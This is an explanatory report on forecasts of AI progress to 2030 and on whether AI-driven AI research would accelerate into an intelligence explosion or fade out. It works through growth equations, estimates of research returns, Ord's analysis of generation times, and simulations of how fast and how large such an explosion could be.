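Governments have mostly responded to these disagreements by planning for several outcomes at once. In *International AI safety report 2026*, Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources summarises the outlook in the international scientific review of that name, which is that by 2030 AI progress could slow or plateau, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically. The law firm Trowers & Hamlins notes that the review uses the OECD's four scenarios, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, so its range of outcomes is not independent of the OECD paper.

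*AI Scenarios 2030*, from Britain's Government Office for Science, presents scenarios that it describes as "not predictions". According to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), the five scenarios range from slow progress with less disruption than expected to a take-off with large economic effects. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* also presents five scenarios, which range from a new "AI winter", a collapse of interest and funding like those of earlier decades, to an intelligence explosion.

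None of the OECD's four scenarios is a rise followed by a taper. The paper sorts futures mainly by how capable AI is in 2030, so a path that shot up until 2028 and then flattened could fall under the same scenario as steady growth. Hobbs and colleagues do say AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then plateau, but they don't develop this into a separate scenario.

Genewein and colleagues divide the future by cause rather than by shape. They describe four pathways from human-level AI to superintelligence:

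- **Scaling:** developers use more computing power, larger models and more data. It is uncertain how much capability each increase buys.
- **Paradigm shifts:** researchers find a new kind of algorithm, at a time nobody can predict.
- **Collectives:** many AI systems work together and achieve what none could alone. Researchers understand little about how abilities emerge in such groups.
- **Recursive improvement:** AI speeds up AI research. Capabilities could explode, "taper out relatively quickly", or do anything in between.

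These pathways can all happen at once, and progress on one can help the others. On the collective pathway, individual systems might stop improving near human level while the number that companies could afford to run kept growing, perhaps into the millions. A graph of the best single model's abilities would then be flat, even as groups of models became able to do work that no human organisation could match. Genewein and colleagues therefore consider a plateau near human level unlikely, at least for AI collectives.

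### How long the paths look alike

The OECD paper gives each scenario a rule for the time horizon on software tasks, starting from 137 minutes and a doubling time of seven months. If progress stalls, the horizon doubles once more and stops. If progress slows, each doubling takes 30% longer than the last, and if it accelerates, each takes 10% less time. The hours below follow from those rules, and the last column gives the paper's own figures in 24-hour days.

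| Scenario | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | 4.6 hours | 4.6 hours | 4.6 hours | 4 hours |
| Slows | 6.7 hours | 14.5 hours | 26 hours | 2 days |
| Continues | 7.5 hours | 25 hours | 81 hours | 24 days |
| Accelerates | 7.9 hours | 36 hours | 265 hours | More than a month |

The slowing and accelerating paths are less than 20% apart after one year and differ tenfold after three. Each measurement could be off by a factor of two, so the difference after one year is far too small to detect.

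In the "slows" scenario, only the growth rate falls. The yearly gain still rises, from about 4 hours in the first year to 8 in the second and 12 in the third. "Accelerates", taken literally, means singular growth, in which the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into 70 months. The paper stops its projections at a task length of one month, and it describes its assumption that each doubling comes 10% faster as fairly arbitrary. If each doubling came 30% faster, AI would reach the capabilities of that scenario in 2027, and with 3% it would take until 2034.

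Other pairs of forecasts could match for much longer. A permanent plateau and a pause between two S-curves look the same until a new method arrives. Fading and runaway growth both begin with AI speeding up research, and they diverge only when the returns to that research become clear. Decades of ordinary economic growth could fit both Hanson's and Vinding's forecasts, since Hanson's next growth mode doesn't have to start on any particular date. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast may never look different from steady exponential growth on a graph of capability, because the difference would be in how people use AI.

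| Shape | Main assumption | Who holds or describes it | Next five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau under present methods | Predicting text can't produce human-level intelligence | LeCun | Gains in coding and mathematics, but no human-level AI from language models |
| Series of S-curves | New methods replace exhausted ones | Kurzweil; Genewein and colleagues | Fast or slow, depending on how near today's ceiling is |
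| Continued exponential growth | Inputs keep growing and capability responds as before | Hobbs and colleagues, as one scenario | Software tasks of about 576 working hours by mid-2030 |
| Steady progress, slow adoption | Institutions change more slowly than technology | Narayanan and Kapoor | Much better AI, used unevenly |
| Speed-up that fades | Self-improvement meets diminishing returns | Naam | Very rapid progress without an explosion |
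| Runaway growth | Each improvement makes the next at least as easy | Kokotajlo and colleagues | Possibly the whole takeoff |
| New growth mode | The economy jumps to a faster exponential, as it did with farming and industry | Hanson | Ordinary growth, or a jump with little warning |
| Growth with many bottlenecks | Energy, industry and tools limit growth as much as thinking does | Vinding | Gradual progress along existing trends |

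## Does AI research done by AI keep accelerating or fade out?

If AI systems took over AI research, better AI would supply more research labour, but each new improvement would take more work because the easiest ones would be found first. Progress would accelerate if the extra labour outweighed the extra difficulty, and fade if it didn't. Economists have long studied how discoveries get harder in ordinary industries, and most of the recent work on the intelligence explosion uses their equation.

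### The growth equation

The economist Charles Jones introduced the equation in 1995, as part of what economists call semi-endogenous growth theory. In the form that Ord uses, it is

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1 − β)

For AI, A is software efficiency, or how much useful work a given amount of computing power can do. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for each researcher's productivity.

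The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. If λ were 1, doubling the number of researchers would double progress. At λ = 0.6, doubling the number increases progress by only 52%, and multiplying it by a thousand increases progress about 63-fold. The gains are smaller because people unknowingly work on the same ideas or wait for one another's results. AI agents may do no better. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that adding agents and computing power to a problem will also add repetition and lost work.

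The exponent β (beta) allows for ideas getting harder to find. At β = 0.5, each time A doubles, the same researchers can achieve only 71% of the previous growth rate.

With a fixed number of human researchers, any β above zero makes the growth rate fall. In Jones's theory, technology keeps growing exponentially only because the number of researchers does. AI researchers are different, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many of them. If AI does all the research, and C is the computing power it runs on, then

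L = CA

Putting CA in place of L gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

and dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

(dA/dt)/A = δ C^λ A^(λ − β)

On a fixed stock of chips, only the last term changes. The growth rate rises with A if λ is larger than β, stays constant if they are equal, and falls if λ is smaller. The returns parameter r is λ/β, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Fully automated research therefore accelerates when r is above 1.

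Some papers define r differently. Ord's r is the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. Both equal 1 when λ equals β, but they can differ otherwise. For example, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5 give 1.2 by the first definition and 1.1 by Ord's.

This example assumes that λ is 0.6 and that the first doubling of software efficiency takes four months. For simplicity, it also assumes that the growth rate changes only when a new doubling starts.

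| Months needed | β = 0.5 (r = 1.2) | Constant pace | β = 0.75 (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Fifth doubling | 3.0 | 4 | 6.1 |
| Tenth doubling | 2.1 | 4 | 10.2 |
| All ten doublings | 30 | 40 | 67 |

If β is 0.5, each doubling takes 93% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings would fit into about 60 months. Ord shows that such singular growth is possible only if the generation time also shrinks towards zero.

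With β at 0.75, progress "fades out" only in the sense that its growth rate falls. Each doubling of software efficiency takes 11% longer than the last, but the yearly gain still rises. After ten doublings, software is 1,024 times as efficient and its growth rate is 35% of what it was at the start, so the yearly gain in efficiency is about 360 times the initial one.

### Estimating r

Researchers can estimate r before AI does any research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the human effort behind it has grown. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson collected such estimates in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

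They give most weight to image recognition, where Epoch AI analysed gains in training efficiency from 2012 to 2022 and measured effort by the number of researchers. The median estimate of r was 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI's central estimates in other areas were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic problem.

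These figures leave out improvements that developers make after training and entirely new abilities. Forethought thinks accounting for each could plausibly double r, and its best guess is 1 to 4. It then lowers this range to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers made the historical gains while their computing power was growing fast, and it would not be growing that way in a software intelligence explosion.

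The final range covers both acceleration and fading. The corrections are about as large as the estimate they correct, and both are judgments rather than measurements. The equation also requires a figure for how efficiently a finished system runs, which determines how many AI researchers the chips can support, but Epoch AI's image-recognition figure measures how efficiently developers can train one.

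Progress could still be very fast for a while if r were below 1. Research would speed up suddenly when AI took it over, even before any feedback, because the hardware used for training could run many AI researchers. Forethought's rough guess is that software efficiency would then double every month or two, whereas it thinks the doubling time is about six months now. If the first doubling took a month and r were 0.7, the next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. AI software would become 32 times as efficient in about ten months before the slowdown was obvious. If r were 3, the three doublings after the first would take 19, 12 and 8 days.

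### Can research labour replace computing power?

AI companies test ideas by training models, which takes a lot of chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into the final training of its models and the rest went into experiments. A million AIs doing research might achieve little if they all had to wait for the same chips.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input, such as labour, can replace another, such as computing power. At zero, the two inputs only work in fixed proportions, like drivers and taxis. At 1 or above, enough extra labour can raise output without limit even if computing power stays the same. Between 0 and 1, extra labour can only raise output up to a maximum, which rises steeply as the elasticity approaches 1. If labour and computing power start out equally important, unlimited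 labour can at most double research output at an elasticity of 0.5, raise it 16-fold at 0.8, and raise it 512-fold at 0.9.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this elasticity in 2025, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. When they treated all research computing alike, the estimate was about 2.6, which would mean that labour easily replaces chips. When they assumed that useful experiments must grow with the leading models, the estimate was about zero. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

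The dispute is mostly about how large experiments must be to be informative. Better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so if researchers can keep learning from experiments of today's size, they can run more of them each year on the same chips. But better software also lets companies train more powerful models on those chips. If experiments are informative only when they are nearly as large as those models' training runs, each one will use as large a share of the chips as before, and researchers will never be able to run more of them.

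Forethought gives several reasons to think small experiments will be enough. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. A large AI workforce could also remove bugs before a run started, stop runs as soon as the result was clear, and choose experiments more carefully. Some improvements, such as better prompts and tools for models to use, don't need large experiments.

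Some discoveries, however, produce large gains only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives large gains when developers train with a lot of computing power and fairly small ones when they use little. Historical estimates of r may have credited researchers with gains that came from growing computing power, and researchers may have been finding the easy improvements at each new scale as it became affordable. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which better algorithms raise capability only up to a limit set by the training hardware. In that case, if the stock of chips stopped growing, capability would stagnate however good the algorithms became.

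If a chip shortage stopped extra labour from helping, research effort would level off. The growth rate would then fall because ideas would still be getting harder to find, but with β at 0.5, the absolute gain each year would keep rising.

### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that self-improving AI systems would gain intelligence at an accelerating rate over a sustained period. He argues that such a strong claim needs strong evidence, and that the evidence from other fields counts against it. For example, doubling the density of computer chips took about 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as it had in the early 1970s. Thorstad also expects that some parts of an AI system will be much harder to improve than others and will hold back the rest, and that physical limits will eventually constrain progress.

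His most distinctive argument is that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only steady improvement in results, as in chess, Go and weather forecasting. An earlier post from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) makes a similar point about machine design. If a self-improving machine's intelligence increases at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its current level, it grows only slightly faster than a straight line.

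Thorstad also examines an argument for continued acceleration from the philosopher David Chalmers, who suggested that a 10% gain in intelligence would bring at least a 10% gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers cited Alan Turing, whose modest advantage over other people in design ability let him design a computer when they would have designed nothing important. Thorstad answers that comparing two humans provides very little evidence about whether such returns would continue over many rounds of improvement, far beyond human ability.

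He is right about that, but the chip example is weaker than it looks. Forethought cites Davidson's estimates that r is about 7 for computer hardware in general and about 5 for the type of chip used in AI, so each doubling of cumulative research spending halved the cost of computing five to seven times. Chip research got much harder, but the returns were still far above the threshold. These estimates count spending on equipment as well as on people, so r for labour alone would be lower. Still, they show that "ideas are getting harder to find" doesn't settle the question, because it implies only that β is above zero.

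The argument from chess holds for ratings but not for the odds of winning. The growth equation also doesn't require smarter AI, because software that halves the cost of running an AI researcher doubles the number of researchers the same budget can run, regardless of their intelligence. If a thousand mediocre researchers are no substitute for one brilliant one, as a critic could fairly argue, then any gain in intelligence would matter more than it does in the equation.

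Thorstad's demand for evidence applies most strongly to Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. It applies less to Forethought, which accepts that r must eventually fall to zero and claims only that it could stay above 1 for some time. A forecast of ten doublings, which would make software about a thousand times as efficient, is a much weaker claim than a forecast of endless acceleration.

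### How strong is the loop today?

The condition r > 1 applies only once AI does all AI research. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition for the present, when humans still do some of the research. They multiply three numbers: the return to research effort, the gain in capability from more efficient software, and the gain in research effort from more capable AI. If the product is above 1, AI progress accelerates without any growth in chips or human staff.

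They put the return to research at 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They also find that each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They have almost no direct evidence on how much an additional ECI point raises research effort, so they calculate the increase needed for the loop to sustain itself, which is at least 15%. At that threshold, each doubling of efficiency roughly doubles the effort going into the next one.

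When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a fourfold gain works out to about 9% per point, compounded. That makes the feedback loop a little over half as strong as it needs to be for AI research to keep accelerating.

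Almost every input here could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Gains of that size would give 2% to 4% per point, making the loop about four to seven times too weak. Research also needs more than labour, so even a true fourfold gain for engineers would raise total research effort by less than fourfold.

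Other corrections make a self-sustaining loop more likely. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that software efficiency improves tenfold a year rather than threefold. Putting that estimate into their formula, with everything else unchanged, lowers the threshold to about 7% a point. That is below the 9% figure, so the loop would already be self-sustaining. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the latest models may be adding more. If staff productivity had risen from two times to four times over the last four points alone, each of those points would have added 19%.

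The calculation also leaves out the revenue from better AI, which pays for more chips. The paper's full model includes this as a further feedback loop. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Naam estimates a much larger shortfall, a factor of 5 to 10. He also argues that AI is much worse at real research than benchmark scores suggest. OpenAI's models succeeded without help on 86% of internal research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Their time horizon at 80% success, meaning the length of task they could complete 80% of the time, stayed at roughly 15 minutes through the first seven months of 2026. Naam would have expected about four hours based on benchmark scores.

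He concedes that the two kinds of task differ. A bigger problem with using these figures to judge the current loop is that they measure unaided success, which indicates how close AI is to running research alone but is a much weaker guide to how much it speeds up the people it works with. An AI that does six hours of work and needs a person to correct it twice has failed as an autonomous researcher, but it has still saved most of a day.

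A feedback loop too weak to sustain itself still speeds up progress while the supply of people and chips keeps growing. If each software improvement leads to another a fifth as large, and so on, the total is 1.25 times the original improvement. Naam's range therefore implies growth 11% to 25% faster than without feedback. The same calculation implies that the loop Cunningham and colleagues estimate would eventually make growth about 2.3 times as fast. Both estimates imply that there is no runaway growth yet, but the second implies a much larger speedup.

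It also means that a laboratory could double its pace without crossing the threshold. METR has reported that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled, though Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* notes the objection that the company's spending on computing power has grown even faster.

Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes work by two other sceptical economists, Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that each unit of AI progress has taken more resources than the last and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. The essay also gives a counter-argument from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. AI went from failing at simple sums to solving famous maths problems in about three years, and he thinks AI research, like mathematics, rewards enormous persistence with many small, overlooked improvements. If he is right, the strength of the loop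 could change too quickly for an average over past models to be much use.

### What full automation would change

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) focus more on what happens once AI can do all the work. They accept, citing Cunningham and colleagues, that the loop is still below the threshold, but think newer systems are getting close. Eth and Davidson are among the paper's more than 20 authors, so it isn't an independent check on Forethought's conclusions.

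Their argument starts with the size of the workforce. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and an AI system uses about half a million to do research that would take a person one working day. If AI reached expert level and cost no more to run than it does now, OpenAI could therefore run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies employ. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in this estimate in either direction.

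They consider four things that could stop this workforce from accelerating progress: diminishing returns, shortages of computing power or data, tasks that AI can't do, and processes that take a fixed amount of time, such as training runs of three months or more. Their evidence on the last two is thin. They report a theoretical result that sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could overcome the limit set by tasks AI can't do, but they have no data on which tasks those will be. Cunningham and colleagues show how much a single process that AI can't improve could limit progress. If a system uses half its computing power on each of two processes, and AI nearly eliminates the computing power one of them needs, the total only halves. Progress then stalls until AI can improve the other process.

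Data may limit some fields much more than others. An AI researcher can change a training program, run it, see at once whether it is faster, and learn from the result. Experiments in biology take longer and produce noisier results. Software research might therefore accelerate while the abilities that matter to most of the economy improve at an ordinary pace. Cunningham and colleagues model this possibility separately.

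Chan and colleagues take their estimates of diminishing returns from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. The 90% ranges for two of the three areas include values below 1. If the central estimates held and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be advancing at ten times today's pace after about a year and a half.

To get that date, they assume a first doubling of 4.5 months and average the estimates for the three areas, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. A λ above 1 is hard to believe because it means that twice as many researchers make more than twice as much progress, and Chan and colleagues themselves warn that extra researchers will duplicate one another's work. Growth in computing power over the same years may have inflated the estimate of λ.

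The date depends heavily on λ. The ratio r = λ/β determines whether progress accelerates, but the difference λ − β determines how quickly. If λ is 0.6 and r stays the same, a tenfold speed-up takes about three years instead of one and a half. Software would also have to become about a million times as efficient, compared with about 370 times in the original calculation, and it might well reach a limit before then.

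The disagreement with Cunningham and colleagues is smaller than it first appears. Suppose AI did all the research labour and better software reduced the compute needed for experiments at the same rate. Each doubling of efficiency would then double research effort, and their condition for acceleration would be a return to research above 1. Their estimate is exactly 1, the boundary between acceleration and fading, and the ranges Chan and colleagues cite lie on both sides of it. If experiments still needed as much compute as before, fully automated research would fall below the boundary under the same formula.

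## What shape would an intelligence explosion have from start to finish?

When r is above 1, the economists' growth equation unrealistically implies infinitely many doublings in a finite time. Ord argues that this is partly because the equation treats self-improvement as continuous, as if every improvement sped up research the moment someone thought of it. In practice, a company has to design, train and deploy a better system before that system can help with the next one. Once a growth model includes that delay, infinite growth becomes much harder to get, and the model can describe a growth rate that rises, peaks and tapers.

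### Faster than exponential but never infinite

Most models of self-improving AI come down to an equation of the form

dA/dt = kA^p

where A is capability and p measures how strongly capability feeds back on its own growth. At p = 1, growth is exponential. At any higher value, even 1.001, A reaches infinity at a finite date, with nothing in between.

Ord shows that the missing middle comes from this particular equation. He writes the general case as dA/dt = f(A). The time A takes to grow from its starting level to infinity is then the integral of 1/f(A), so A reaches infinity in finite time only if that integral is finite. For f(A) = A log A the integral is infinite, so A stays finite at every date even though it eventually outgrows every exponential.

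A growth rate proportional to A^0.1 leads to infinity in a finite time and one proportional to log A does not, but the difference can take a long time to show. Both rates double as A goes from a thousand to a million. As A goes from a million to a trillion, the rate proportional to log A doubles again, while the one proportional to A^0.1 quadruples.

Growth at a rate of A log A could describe a population of A researchers who each become slightly more productive as their number grows, because ideas spread. Kurzweil preferred this form in 2003 because he couldn't see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge. Ord thinks few equations fall into this middle zone, and that a little duplicated work could push growth out of it.

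### Why generation time matters

The generation time is how long one turn of the self-improvement loop takes. Ord compares the loop to a microphone that picks up sound from the loudspeaker it feeds. If the two are 30 metres apart, the howl grows in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to cross the gap. Those steps are too short to matter, but one turn of an AI loop can take months if it involves a new training method, or decades if it involves a successor to today's chipmaking machines.

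Suppose a level A starts at 1 and each generation adds A² to it. If the growth is continuous, with dA/dt = A², the level reaches infinity after one generation time. If it happens in steps, the level has only reached 2 by then, and the next four generations raise it to 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. That is far faster than exponential growth, but the level is finite after any number of generations.

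To allow for generations that get shorter, Ord proves what he calls the Singularity Theorem. If T_n is the length of the nth generation and ΔA_n is the improvement it brings, growth is singular if and only if

- the sum of all the T_n is finite, and
- the sum of all the ΔA_n is infinite.

He calls the first the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's puzzle about finishing infinitely many steps, and the second the boundlessness condition. The proof is short. If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many generations fit before any date, and finitely many finite improvements can't add up to infinity. If the improvements have a finite total, A has a ceiling. If both conditions hold, A passes every level in a finite time.

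An endless series of AI generations can fit into a finite time only if the generations shorten quickly enough. If the nth generation takes 12/n months (12, 6, 4, 3 and so on), the first hundred take 62 months, the first million take 173 months, and the total grows without limit. If the first generation takes 12 months and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before, the whole series takes 60 months. The intervals shrink faster still in Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model, where AI researchers run on the computers they improve, so each doubling of computer speed halves the wait for the next. If the first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months and so on, the whole series takes four years.

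The size of each improvement hardly matters to the theorem. If generation times shrink fast enough, growth is singular even when each generation adds only one unit of capability. If they don't, no improvement is large enough to make it singular. Doubling times can't replace generation times here, because they also depend on the size of each improvement. If every generation takes four months, but successive generations multiply capability by 2, 4 and 16, the doubling time falls from four months to two and then to one. Growth still isn't singular, because the generations don't get shorter.

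Ord concludes that an intelligence explosion would by default grow faster than exponentially but without a singularity, because the time each generation takes probably can't shrink towards zero. Such growth happens whenever each generation's gain in intelligence rises more than proportionally with the level of intelligence already reached.

A process that never becomes singular can still grow much faster early on than one that does. In one of Ord's examples, successive generations take 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, and each multiplies A by 2^A. If A starts at 1, it reaches 2,048 after the third generation and a number with 620 digits after the fourth, just over two years in, yet this process never becomes singular. In another example, generation times shrink very slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, and the nth generation adds only 1/n to A. That process is singular, but after a million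 generations and more than 13 years it has added only about 14 to A, and it takes about a century to reach infinity. If progress has a ceiling anywhere, the non-singular process would hit it almost at once. Ord acknowledges that his categories depend on behaviour at infinity and might not carry over neatly to a process that stops short of it.

### Four phases

A minimum generation time would stop the growth rate from rising long before capability stopped rising. Ord uses this to sketch an intelligence explosion from start to finish. At first, people do all the research and capability grows exponentially at human speed. As AI takes over more of the work, generations get shorter and the growth rate rises, but this rise slows as generation times approach their minimum. Capability then grows exponentially at machine speed until it nears a ceiling and levels off like an ordinary S-curve.

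In this sequence the growth rate itself starts flat, rises, stays at a peak and tapers.

In a simple model, the first generation of AI takes 12 months, and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before, but never less than a month. Each generation multiplies the capability level A by 2/(1 + A/K), where the ceiling K is 2^30 (about 1.07 billion) times the starting level. Capability almost exactly doubles with each generation until A is a noticeable fraction of K, then grows more slowly as it approaches the ceiling.

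| Month | Generations completed | Level | Growth per month from then on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 6% |
| 35 | 4 | 16 | 15% |
| 50 | 8 | 256 | 41% |
| 56 | 12 | 4,096 | 100% |
| 68 | 24 | 17 million | 97% |
| 71 | 27 | 119 million | 80% |
| 74 | 30 | 537 million | 33% |
| 77 | 33 | 954 million | 6% |
| 80 | 36 | 1,057 million | 0.8% |

The growth rate takes 56 months to climb from 6% to 100% a month. It stays near its peak for about a year, then falls back to 6% in only nine months. The largest monthly gains come around month 74, when the growth rate has already fallen to a third of its peak.

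Without the one-month minimum, the first 56 months would be the same, but capability would reach half the ceiling by month 60 instead of month 74. The thirtieth generation would take less than 14 hours, including training and testing, which is hard to believe and a good reason to include some minimum in the model.

Ord's machine-speed exponential also depends on each generation multiplying capability by a constant factor. If each generation instead added a fixed 100 units, and generations stopped getting shorter at one month, capability would then rise in a straight line. The growth rate would taper even without a ceiling, from 10% a month at a level of 1,000 to 1% at a level of 10,000.

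Ord thinks an intelligence explosion could stall long before it reaches the limit of intelligence. It could reach the limits of today's kind of chip or algorithm, run out of data in some fields, or produce systems too complex to keep improving. Two explosions could therefore go through the same four phases and end at very different levels.

The choice of scale affects the phases too. A logarithmic index would turn the machine-speed exponential into a straight line, but it couldn't remove a singularity, because the logarithm of a quantity that goes to infinity also goes to infinity. But some measures can become infinite after only a finite improvement. Suppose a system's error rate falls steadily from 10% to zero. The average number of tasks between errors rises from 10 to 20 when the rate reaches 5%, to 100 when it reaches 1%, and then to infinity, though the system has only become perfectly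 reliable at one kind of task. Ord thinks time horizons behave in much the same way, so an infinite time horizon would not mean infinite intelligence.

Ord expects the four phases if self-improvement becomes explosive. He thinks an explosion is credible but probably won't happen, according to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, 80,000 Hours' summary of an interview recorded in July 2026. Even AI with the full range of human research skills might only keep progress going despite rising complexity. The second phase would then be weak or missing, and capability could go from human-speed growth to a plateau with only a modest speed-up in between.

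### How short can a generation get?

The most obvious minimum is the time it takes to train a new model. Tom Davidson examined it in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), which he describes as a rough research note. At the time, training a leading model took about three months.

Davidson estimates that once AI does all AI research, software efficiency must double about five times before software progress becomes twice as fast. To make the whole loop twice as fast, developers also have to halve the training time. They can use one more doubling to train an equally capable model with half the computing, instead of a better model with the same amount. The loop then needs six doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. In an extreme scenario where one doubling would have been enough, the loop now needs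 two, so retraining slows acceleration by a larger proportion.

The delay is bigger in his spreadsheet models, where AI research is automated before training runs get any shorter. The figures are the months until software efficiency reaches infinity in the model.

| Doublings needed to double the pace of research | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
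| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Davidson concludes that a software intelligence explosion is unlikely to be over within ten months if training runs still take three months when it starts. If AI takes over research gradually, companies have time to shorten training runs before the explosion starts, and the delay from training is closer to 20%.

This reasoning supports continued acceleration, but it doesn't refute Ord. Every trajectory in the spreadsheets that goes to infinity requires training times to shrink towards zero. Davidson notes that shortening a training run also depends on splitting the work among enough chips at once, and that retraining could be a much larger obstacle if developers can't split the work this way.

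A minimum training time matters only if training runs shrink to that minimum before software reaches its ceiling. If runs start at three months and halve in length with every six doublings of software efficiency, they fall to a week after about 22 doublings and to a day after about 39. With a ceiling 30 doublings away, a minimum of a week would produce Ord's machine-speed phase. If the minimum were a day, runs would never get that short, and the growth rate would keep rising until the ceiling brought it down.

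Some improvements don't require a new model. Davidson thinks that using finished models more efficiently and improving them after training could allow a very fast takeoff without retraining from scratch. Ord accepts that some improvement loops take only seconds, such as an AI agent rewriting its scaffold (the surrounding software that gives a model its tools and instructions), but he expects their gains to run out quickly if the model stays the same. Neither has measured how far these short loops can go. If they can make software hundreds of times more efficient, we can't infer much from training time about how fast an explosion could be.

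A lack of suitable training data could also make each generation take longer. Today's models learn established techniques from many human-written explanations and examples, which wouldn't exist for a technique an AI had just invented. And once AI surpasses human experts, developers can no longer get better training data just by hiring them. A Forethought post on data bottlenecks argues that both problems would slow an explosion but wouldn't stop it from accelerating, because they would slow every stage to a similar degree.

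Ord's theorem supports the logic. If every generation in the worked example took 1.5 times as long and had no minimum length, the total would rise from 60 months to 90, which is still finite. But that multiplier has to stay the same. If it grew by 25% with each generation, it would cancel the 20% reduction, and every generation would take as long as the first. Forethought gives reasons why AI might get better at learning new techniques, which would shrink the multiplier, but it doesn't measure whether each new technique would be equally hard to learn.

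### How quick, and how big?

Ord describes the stages without estimating how long they would last. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulate software progress on a fixed stock of chips, starting when AI can do all AI research. The simulation has three main inputs:

- how much faster software progress becomes when AI takes over the research
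- the returns parameter r
- the distance to the limits, meaning how much more efficient AI software could still become.

As software nears its limits, r falls and progress slows. Davidson and Houlden run the simulation many times, drawing the inputs at random from ranges they consider plausible. They estimate about a 60% chance of more than three years' worth of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years' worth.

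A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, which came from both better software and more computing power. In the simulation, all of it has to come from software. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, three years of progress is a thousandfold improvement and ten years is a ten-billionfold one. The 20% result is therefore possible only if the limits in the simulation are often at least that far away.

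Nobody knows how far away they are. In a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, one author says he asked various people how AI could become more efficient than the human brain and how large they guessed the gains would be, then had others review the results. He calls these estimates especially speculative. He also accepts that the real uncertainty is much wider than the simulation's range, and that a wider range would put more probability on very dramatic explosions.

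That concession matters much more for the 20% figure, for ten years of progress, than for the 60% figure, for three years. Three years of progress requires only a thousandfold improvement, which is possible whether the limit is a billion or a trillion times today's efficiency, but ten years of progress is impossible if the limit is only a billion times. A wider range could also include limits much closer than Davidson and Houlden assume, which would lower both figures.

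The three inputs don't include a generation time, and adding one could change the results considerably. In the worked example, capability doubles twelve times in the fastest twelve months, a 4,096-fold improvement. That is about 3.6 years of progress at the recent pace, so the example passes the lower mark even with a one-month minimum. To fit ten years of progress into one, capability would have to double every 11 days.

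With three-month training runs, a company could complete only four generations in a year. To fit three years of progress into that year, each generation would have to make AI about 5.6 times as efficient. To fit in ten years of progress, each would have to make it about 316 times as efficient. A 5.6-fold gain is demanding but imaginable, while a 316-fold gain would require either much shorter training runs or very large gains from methods that need no retraining. Davidson's work on retraining therefore suggests that the ten-year outcome is less likely than the simulation implies, unless companies have already shortened their training runs by the time AI takes over.

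### What ends the fast phase?

In Ord's account, the minimum generation time first stops the growth rate from rising, and the ceiling later brings it down. In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, research gets harder as software approaches its limits, and acceleration ends when r falls below 1. If r starts below 1, the growth rate peaks as soon as AI takes over and then falls.

The simulation's mechanism can start the taper long before software reaches its limit. Suppose r begins at 1.5, the limit is 33 doublings away (about a ten-billionfold improvement), and r falls by an equal amount with each doubling until it reaches zero at the limit. It drops below 1 after 11 doublings, so the growth rate peaks when software is about 2,000 times as efficient as at the start and could still improve another four-millionfold. In the worked example of Ord's phases, by contrast, growth is still 97% a month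 after 24 of the 30 doublings.

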